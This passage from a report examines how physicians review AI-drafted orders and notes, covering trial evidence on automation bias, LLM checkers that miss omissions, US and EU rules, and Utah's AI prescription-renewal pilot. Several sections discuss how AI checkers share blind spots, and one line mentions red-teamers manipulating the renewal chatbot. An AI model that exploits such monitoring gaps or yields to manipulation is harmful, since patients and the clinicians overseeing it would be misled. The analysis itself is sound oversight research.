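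The accuracy figure is meant to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes, and the light is meant to show which recommendations to check most carefully. The light's color depends on the average of three LLMs' confidence ratings for the recommendation. In the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange if it is in between. The plan lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 rates advice it wrote itself.

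The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. The cues might offset about half of that drop, but this is a loose comparison because the trials used different models.

The score also covers the three cases with good advice, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily. The physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial how much the light contributed. The trial has so far been reported only in a preprint.

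The light can warn of an error only if the rating models give the wrong advice low confidence scores. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If GPT-5.1 gives a wrong diagnosis 95% and the other two models give it 40%, the average is 58% and the light turns red. If one model gives it 75% and the others give it 100%, the average is 92% and the light stays orange. If all three models give wrong advice high scores, the physician sees the same orange or green light as she would for good advice.

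Using several models helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, all three will miss only 2.7% of errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose no model can detect 20% of the errors, perhaps because the decisive fact is missing, as with Ruth Keller's warfarin, and each model misses 12.5% of the rest. Each model still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the same 20% or so. A fourth model would barely change that figure, and the physician would see a reassuring light for exactly these errors.

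The trial provides little evidence about this problem because the models rated errors that the researchers wrote. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other models might make the same ones because they were trained on similar texts.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Software can hide its proposal until the physician has entered her own diagnosis or choice of drug, so that she has something to compare it with. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* gives another reason for physicians to keep reasoning for themselves, which is that a clinician who relies on AI may hand over the reasoning and also stop judging whether the AI's reasoning is adequate.

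The trial by Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's analysis first with physicians who answered first. Overall scores were similar, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That group was also about a minute faster per case, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, which widened it to 92 seconds.

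Deciding first may still be a good safeguard. It may make a physician less willing to change her mind, which would protect her from bad advice but also make her benefit less from good advice. Everett's trial could measure only that drawback. The AI scored 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who followed its advice usually did well.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from an LLM system called CORA, with passages from guidelines or a textbook, and could change their own. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. So the physicians lost about a third of these right answers even though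 they had decided first, which is close to the estimate for Goddard's GPs. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell how many more right answers they would have lost that way.

This safeguard takes no extra time when the software only records a physician's drug order, because the physician has already chosen the drug. When the software suggests a diagnosis, an extra minute per case would add up over a day, so a clinic might require the safeguard only for new diagnoses and high-risk drugs.

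### Links to the evidence

If each staged order links to the transcript lines it is based on, the physician can check the order without reading the whole conversation. But the links have to be right, and even the best program in the order-extraction competition often cited incomplete or wrong lines.

Links may also save less time than vendors hope. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, with charts of the patient's data next to the text. They found information easily, but the reviews took as long as before because the physicians still had to check everything.

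The more serious worry is that a link can make a wrong proposal look well supported. Chanda's physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
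| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Checking the evidence was sensible, because CORA was right about 93% of the time when most raters thought a passage supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up a right one.

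The second row contains only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch, so the researchers can't show that the citations caused the switches. They suggest that software should flag weak search results and indicate whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject, but they haven't tested these designs.

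Transcript links show only what people said, but they can mislead in a similar way. If the software stages amoxicillin for Ruth, the link will lead to a line where her physician says "amoxicillin", and only the rest of the sentence shows that she rejected it. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, describes a consultation in which the clinician explicitly took back a treatment and two of the products recorded it as given. A link should therefore show the lines before and after the one it cites, though that adds a little reading.

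### Explanations

An explanation of the AI's reasoning may make its proposal more convincing to physicians instead of helping them find the faulty step. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from LLMs, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although some of the explanations contained errors.

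Chanda and colleagues cite similar results from radiology, where heatmap explanations made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. Physicians also don't necessarily turn to an explanation when they need it. In the simulated intensive care ward, they paid no more attention to the explanations when doses were unsafe.

An explanation might help more if it listed what information the software lacked. "No medication list from other prescribers" would give Ruth's physician a reason to ask about warfarin, while "Pneumonia, no severe penicillin-free alternative needed" would only give her a reason to agree. This is only an argument, and physicians could learn to skip such a line if it appeared on every order.

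### One signature or many

If one button signs every order, a physician can approve an order she has never looked at. Requiring separate approval at least makes her go to each order, but clicking quickly becomes a habit. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants had to judge each recommendation separately and still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The way options are presented can influence prescribing, though. In a trial reported by Medical Economics (2025), physicians were more likely to switch from an existing treatment plan when they saw several alternatives than when they saw one. In a scenario about an opioid refill, those shown several were nearly twice as likely to move away from the opioid. Showing Ruth's doxycycline next to two other suitable antibiotics might likewise make her physician choose among them instead of just accepting it. However, the trial didn't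 involve AI, and all of its alternatives were reasonable. If the software had the diagnosis wrong, all three antibiotics could be wrong too.

A compromise is to let physicians sign routine orders together but require separate approval for new drugs, changed doses and drugs that can do serious harm. At 20 seconds per order, a physician who signs 60 orders a day would spend 20 minutes approving them all separately, but only five minutes if 15 needed separate approval. The case for this compromise also rests on reasoning rather than evidence, but there is evidence about where to focus those five minutes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that missing or wrong information about allergies and medications made up the largest group of failures in the audit of three scribes.

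### Fixed rules and ignored alerts

Rule-based checks of doses, allergies and interactions have an advantage over checks by another LLM because the rules apply however convincing an order looks. For example, a rule can bar amoxicillin for any patient with a penicillin allergy. In the Australian experiment, correct alerts helped medical students a great deal, but when the system failed to show an alert, they did worse than with no alert system.

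Physicians in practice also override most alerts, because so many are false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous. A check that flags eight of them and also 10% of the safe orders produces 107 alerts, of which 99 are false. A physician who dismisses nine out of ten alerts without reading them will notice about one of the eight dangerous orders. If the clinic narrows the rules so that they flag only 2% of the safe orders and still catch the same eight dangerous ones, she gets about 28 alerts, and more than a quarter of them are real. However, narrower rules may miss some dangerous orders that the broad ones caught.

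Clinics can also follow up on ignored alerts, as Penda Health in Kenya did when it coached its clinicians to act on the LLM's red alerts. Unresolved alerts became less common, but Penda fixed technical delays at the same time, so the coaching may explain only part of the decrease. Coaching also takes staff time that a rule doesn't.

The screen could show what the software has checked, so that physicians don't read too much into the absence of an alert. "No interactions found with the four drugs on file" would remind the physician that Ruth might be taking a fifth drug that isn't on file.

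### A pharmacist or a second model

A pharmacist has different training from a physician and sometimes different information, such as a record of Ruth's warfarin. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which pharmacists' reviews reduced inappropriate prescribing and hospital readmissions. In one children's hospital, pharmacists found at least one prescribing error in 81% of discharge prescriptions, although the figure doesn't show how many errors were serious. Yang and colleagues also point out that these reviews take time, depend on the pharmacist's expertise and are hard to expand because there are too few trained pharmacists.

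The pharmacist also needs to know the diagnosis to catch drugs that don't fit it, which is one of the 14 kinds of prescription error that Yang and colleagues list. A second reviewer may also make the first less careful. A physician who knows that a pharmacist will check every order may leave drug interactions to the pharmacist, while the pharmacist assumes that the physician has already asked the patient about other drugs.

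A second LLM is cheaper, but it can be very poor at noticing what a note leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested models that check a note for errors against the consultation transcript. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The faulty note either lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered statement. They counted how often the model rated the faulty note below the correct one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

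The eight versions tested did this in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission. When the models were given one note at a time, as they would be in a clinic, no version reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than correct notes. Neither rewording the instructions nor having the models vote solved the problem. A vote can't reveal an omission that all the models miss, which is the same shared-error problem as in the traffic light example.

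What helped was replacing the open question of whether anything was missing with a series of narrow ones. The software first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues built one version that checks each fact separately and another that does everything in a single request:

| | Separate checks | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
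| Correct notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Relative cost per note | 1 | About 0.1 |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The single request would flag 74 of these and about 50 correct notes, so 126 faulty notes would pass. The separate checks would flag 49 faulty notes and 22 correct ones. They also identify the missing fact, so the physician can deal with each flag faster. These rates may not hold for a real product, because the settings had to be readjusted for notes from commercial scribes.

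Physicians may be able to catch some of the omissions that a second model misses. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Both rates were low, but the result means a physician and a second model don't necessarily miss the same things.

*CARE* (2026) tested a tool that shows clinicians the source sentences a summary may have left out. The clinician and the tool together covered 79.0% of the important omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians without the tool. This comparison overstates the benefit, because an omission counted as covered once the tool displayed it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. Clinicians themselves found 9.9 percentage points more of the omissions with the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three clinicians took part, and all three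 co-wrote the paper.

### Test errors in the queue

The planted-error method could also work as a routine check. A clinic would slip a few wrong orders into each physician's queue, make sure none reach the pharmacy, and count how many she catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. Because the clinic knows which orders are wrong, it could measure her catch rate directly, which few other checks on a working physician can do.

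Test errors might also keep physicians alert by making errors less rare. This hasn't been shown empirically, and the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues is some evidence against it, because participants still accepted bad recommendations despite frequent errors and immediate feedback.

Even as a way to measure a physician's catch rate, planting test errors is slow. If she stops 14 of 20, her observed rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. At one test error a week, collecting those 20 results takes about five months. The test errors also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because a physician who stops a thousandfold overdose may still sign an order for the wrong antibiotic. If a test order slipped past the block, a real patient could get the wrong drug, so the orders should be for invented patients, though physicians may learn to recognise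 them.

### Limits on the queue

A daily limit on cases should stop a clinic from using all the time it saves to see more patients. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, argues that practices should schedule time for review instead of assuming that the AI got it right. Bala, an analyst in the medical billing industry, offers this as advice, not as a trial result.

The right limit on how many cases a physician reviews per day depends on how long a proper review takes. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes, a physician who reviews at the pace of Google's AMIE simulation can do about 40 cases in an eight-hour day. A limit also means that some patients wait longer or don't get seen.

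The benefit is harder to establish because the planted-error experiments didn't show that more time solves the problem. A limit lets physicians look properly but doesn't ensure that they will, so it seems most useful when combined with a measure of the errors they catch.

### What a correction rate can show

Most software already records how often physicians change its proposals, so this is the cheapest measure of review. It is also easy to misread. Here are two imaginary clinics whose physicians change about 2% of the orders:

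| Per 1,000 orders | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders from the AI | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong orders changed | 9 | 10 |
| Right orders changed | 10 | 10 |
| Total changed | 19 | 20 |
| Wrong orders signed | 1 | 40 |

Suppose the AI in clinic B makes errors five times as often as the AI in clinic A, and physicians catch 90% of the errors in clinic A but only 20% in clinic B. Physicians would correct nearly the same share of the AI's orders in both clinics, but those in clinic B would sign wrong orders 40 times as often.

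Real editing data have the same ambiguity. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Across 960 AI-drafted notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The untouched notes may be a sign that physicians stop checking when a tool is nearly always right, as Bala believes, or they may have needed no changes. Physicians who rated 356 notes in the same pilot gave 68% of them the top score, so good notes could account for all the untouched ones.

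Heavy editing isn't reliable evidence of careful review either. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave the top score to all 26 notes they rated, yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They seem to have been rewriting for style, although with only three specialists that is a guess. Restoring a lost "null" before "demyelination" also adds almost nothing to the percentage, while rewriting a paragraph adds a lot. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes the same criticism of similarity scores for whole notes, which don't show what content clinicians changed.

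Clinics can learn more from these data by counting changes to the drug, dose and diagnosis separately from changes in wording. They can also watch for trends, as Taylor recommends. If every physician's correction rate falls in the week of a software update, the AI has probably improved. If one physician's rate falls over several months while her colleagues' rates stay the same, she may have stopped reading. A clinic that penalises low correction rates will learn less, because physicians can meet a target by making trivial edits.

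To find out how many wrong orders get through, a clinic needs a second clinician to recheck a random sample of signed orders, preferably against the recording and the chart. Checking 300 orders at two minutes each takes ten hours, and even if the second clinician finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The clinic also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

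## What does the law require of the sign-off, and where has it been dropped?

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it is designed so that a physician can check the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't depend on whether physicians check them. Utah has agreed to let AI renew certain prescriptions without a physician's prior approval, although the first such programme hasn't yet reached that stage.

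### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria, which two law firms describe in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In plain terms:

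1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one, rather than to a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

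The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it revised in January. The 2022 version treated a single recommendation as riskier than a list of options, because of automation bias. The agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This protects vendors less than the exemption does, because the FDA can reverse an enforcement policy without asking Congress.

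Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA revised the guidance without seeking public comment. They add that the agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI, yet the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. Vendors therefore have to work out for themselves how it applies to an LLM, which can give different answers to the same transcript.

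Suppose Ruth Keller's physician hasn't chosen a drug yet, and the software stages doxycycline on the basis of the transcript:

| Criterion | Ruth's case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | The software uses only the words of the conversation | Meets it, though software that analysed the sound of her cough might not |
| Medical information | The software uses the transcript, her chart and a guideline | Meets it |
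| Recommendation to a professional | The physician sees one drug in an order that is ready to sign | Unclear, but the 2026 enforcement policy may help |
| Basis open to review | The physician sees whatever evidence the vendor chose to display | Depends on the screen |

If the screen links the order to the lines about Ruth's fever and penicillin rash and cites a pneumonia guideline, the physician can check the order against them and reach her own view. The vendor then has a good case for the exemption. She has little to check the order against if the screen shows only the drug and one sentence of the LLM's reasoning. She would not learn about the missing warfarin from either screen.

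The criteria concern the software's purpose, so the product doesn't become a medical device if physicians at a clinic sign every suggestion within two seconds. A vendor's software could qualify for the exemption even if users catch only a third of its errors.

ScopeAI chooses the questions for an assistant to ask and then proposes a plan. Akido argues that it doesn't need FDA approval because a physician must approve its recommendations. But mandatory approval isn't one of the four criteria. A physician can approve a plan without being able to review its basis, and a remote physician doesn't get answers to questions that ScopeAI didn't choose. The assistant who reads out the questions may not count as a health professional. Akido's best reply is that the physician gets the transcript and the system's reasons and can ask the patient to come in. Whether that is enough depends on how ScopeAI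 presents its evidence and how Akido describes the system's purpose.

### Rules for notes, messages and orders

State rules on AI scribes vary. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording starts, while Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note, PYMNTS reports. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has no specific rule on telling patients about AI scribes. Hospitals' own rules don't reliably fill the gap, since nearly half of the 3,151 physicians in a Doximity survey said their institution's AI policies were "still evolving".

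California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages that no clinician has read. The disclaimer is useful to patients, but they may assume that a message without one is correct, even though the physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the errors in AI-written drafts.

Prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids have stricter signing rules. The US Drug Enforcement Administration requires electronic prescribers to confirm their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code from a separate device. Staff can prepare the prescription, but only the prescriber can sign it. The extra step makes it harder for someone else to sign in the prescriber's name, but it doesn't show that the prescriber read the prescription.

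The federal government may also require less of the companies that make health records software. The Biden administration introduced "model cards", which let clinicians click to see what data developers had used to train an AI tool. The Trump administration has proposed dropping the cards and no longer requiring developers to test their systems with doctors and nurses. Public comment closed in February 2026, according to HealthDay (2026). Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, a records software company, thinks companies would still have to run the tests but wouldn't have to report the results.

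Usability matters for sign-off because a confusing screen can lead a physician to approve the wrong product. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the MedStar hospital group who studies how people use technology, gives the example of a physician trying to order Tylenol and finding 30 versions on the list. Supporters of the proposed changes say the existing rules slow innovation, and Abridge's general counsel calls the changes a "necessary modernization".

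Officials also say that few clinicians used the model cards. A physician with 60 orders in her queue won't stop to read about training data before signing, but a hospital could use the information when deciding whether to buy the software, and the American Hospital Association wants to keep it. Ratwani told HealthDay that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. HealthDay also cites a comparison of 11 AI scribes for the Veterans Health Administration, in which the AI notes were worse overall than notes written by people.

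AI developers also impose conditions by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review medical content before it reaches consumers. The developer can cut off a customer who breaks these terms, but the terms don't define an adequate review.

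### Europe, Britain and Australia

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. In the United States, letting clinicians review the basis for software's recommendations can keep it out of device regulation, whereas in the EU human oversight is an additional duty for software the law already treats as high-risk.

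Article 14 doesn't yet bind vendors, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Awareness alone may not help much, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues.

Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, even if it makes no suggestions. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration instead regards a scribe as a medical device if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician hasn't stated. So in Australia, a scribe that isn't a medical device could produce an order for Ruth's doxycycline if her physician named the drug aloud, but not if the software suggested it.

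### Who is liable when a signed order does harm?

If the doxycycline strengthens Ruth's warfarin and she bleeds, she will probably sue the physician who signed the order and the physician's clinic. US courts generally judge a physician by what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and a careful colleague would have asked what other drugs Ruth was taking. The physician can't expect to escape liability by saying that the software proposed the order. Ruth could also sue the vendor, but it would argue that it sold an aid to a professional who made the final decision.

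*The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an overview of state policy by the law firm Holland & Knight, also finds that states are willing to let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to stay accountable.

The main objection is that the physician takes the blame without having real control. She didn't choose the model and can't inspect it, and her employer decides how many cases she reviews. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A clinic could keep a physician in the process mainly so that somebody is responsible when it fails.

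The usual argument for holding the signing physician responsible is that liability gives her a reason to look carefully, and that she is often the last person in the clinic who can stop the order. This works for errors she can detect, such as a tenfold overdose on the screen, but not for a penicillin allergy that the software left out of both the transcript and the summary of a visit she didn't attend. A fairer rule would assign more of the liability to whoever could have prevented the error, which would be the vendor for the lost allergy, and the clinic if it gave her only one minute per case.

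### What Utah agreed to

In October 2025, Utah officials signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI chatbot asks patients about their health. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state temporarily waives some of its rules so that the AI can authorise prescription renewals. The company could ask for one extension of up to a year.

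A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the photograph and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests, then either recommends renewal or refers the patient to a physician. The company charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

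A prescription database could show drugs from other clinics, such as Ruth's warfarin, but not a bleeding ulcer or a worrying blood test. In May 2026, the state examined whether to require access to the patient's EHR. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of that access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

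The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, and some press descriptions made the list sound safer than it was. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the programme excluded drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the list included lisinopril for blood pressure and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and physicians usually order periodic blood tests for both. The list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

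Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, after the AI has issued them |

The agreement sets the first limit at 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. If each patient renewed one prescription and physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%. There would also be an average of only 1.3 patients per drug, so phase one may provide almost no evidence about the less common drugs.

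Sampling in phase three can estimate the error rate over time, but it is poor at stopping individual errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. The physician would still have to recognise the error, and by then the patient might have been taking the drug for weeks.

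Pharmacists remain a check throughout. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell them that an AI issued the renewal, and they can refer any case to a Doctronic physician.

### What the first months showed

The programme has moved more slowly than the early headlines suggested. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) found in July that physicians were reviewing all of the AI's decisions, although Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* had reported that no physician had to review them. Physicians were still reviewing all of them in October, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

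Utah has published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| The AI's decision | The physician agreed | The physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought the AI was too cautious |

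Without prior review, those 65 renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Many might have done no harm, because a missing blood test can turn out to be normal. According to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the programme, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated none of the disagreements as worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks typical users are unlikely to be harmed.

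The 91% agreement on renewals (655 of 720) doesn't measure accuracy, because the physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. A question it failed to ask could mislead them too. Automation bias would also increase agreement.

The state has set a stricter standard for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI's decisions more than 98% of the time in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum, and 91% would fall well short of Legion's. However, physicians who sign everything unread would meet any such threshold. The state could guard against this by having independent physicians assess some cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

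### The name on the prescription

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician employed or contracted by Doctronic whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who doesn't deal with the patient. Patients remain free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But the legal scholar Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, finds the contract unclear about how far the company is accountable for errors that injure patients. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

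Utah can waive only its own laws. Doctronic would struggle to use the federal exemption for decision support, because its chatbot deals directly with patients. Its executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It later told AP that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots. So the company operates without a federal decision that its software is safe or that it needs federal review.

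### From renewals to first prescriptions

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. These are new prescriptions, so no physician has previously decided that the patient needs the drug. The patient scans their face with a phone and answers health questions. The AI scores the acne and chooses one of eight creams or gels.

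A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews them weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The drugs are much less dangerous than blood thinners, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But the software analyses images of skin, which makes it even harder to fit within the federal exemption than Doctronic's.

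Nolla also met with the state's Medical Licensing Board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's agreement has no such requirement. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots, in which August AI handles refills and Expect Fitness provides exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders. The Expect Fitness software also assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire.

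Other states may follow. AP reports that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

### Should a physician have to approve renewals?

Utah wants to automate prescription renewals partly because some patients can't get them in time. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary-care physicians. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may miss doses and have a higher risk of stroke. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, says automation could also lower costs and give clinicians more time for complex cases.

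Doctronic also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects and other drugs may check more than the physician it replaces. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published result comes close to supporting that. Three months into the programme, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits. Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which didn't test renewals. In that study, its AI chose the same top diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases.

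The American Medical Association objects that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", AP reports. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Becker's Hospital Review reports concerns that AI could miss subtle signs or drug interactions, and that people with addictions could manipulate it to get drugs. The ban on controlled substances addresses much of the concern about manipulation but does little about missed signs. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

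The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar argument in April, when 11 of its members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that he often finds changes in a patient's history after six months. For example, a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer.

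State officials refused to suspend the programme. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every renewal and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. The physician review addresses the objection only in phase one, because the later phases are meant to reduce it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complains that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

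After safety concerns, the state removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, says the AI has so far been too cautious, and the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests support that. But the same results include 65 renewals that a physician wouldn't approve without more information, which suggests the AI isn't cautious enough with some patients.

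Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state bills to license medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have an interest in who does the work, but neither interest is evidence of how many patients would be harmed.

The dispute depends largely on what would happen to these patients without the chatbot. An automatic renewal of apixaban could be fatal if Smith would have examined the patient and found the ulcer, but the chatbot's questions might have revealed the ulcer if a hurried clinic would have renewed the drug without contacting her. Neither side has published figures on how often ordinary renewals in Utah involve a real reassessment. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the state should have demanded data on refills before letting the programme start. Doctronic plans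 to publish peer-reviewed studies, but these would settle the question only if they compared its renewals with those of ordinary clinics, not just with the opinions of physicians who have already seen the AI's answer.
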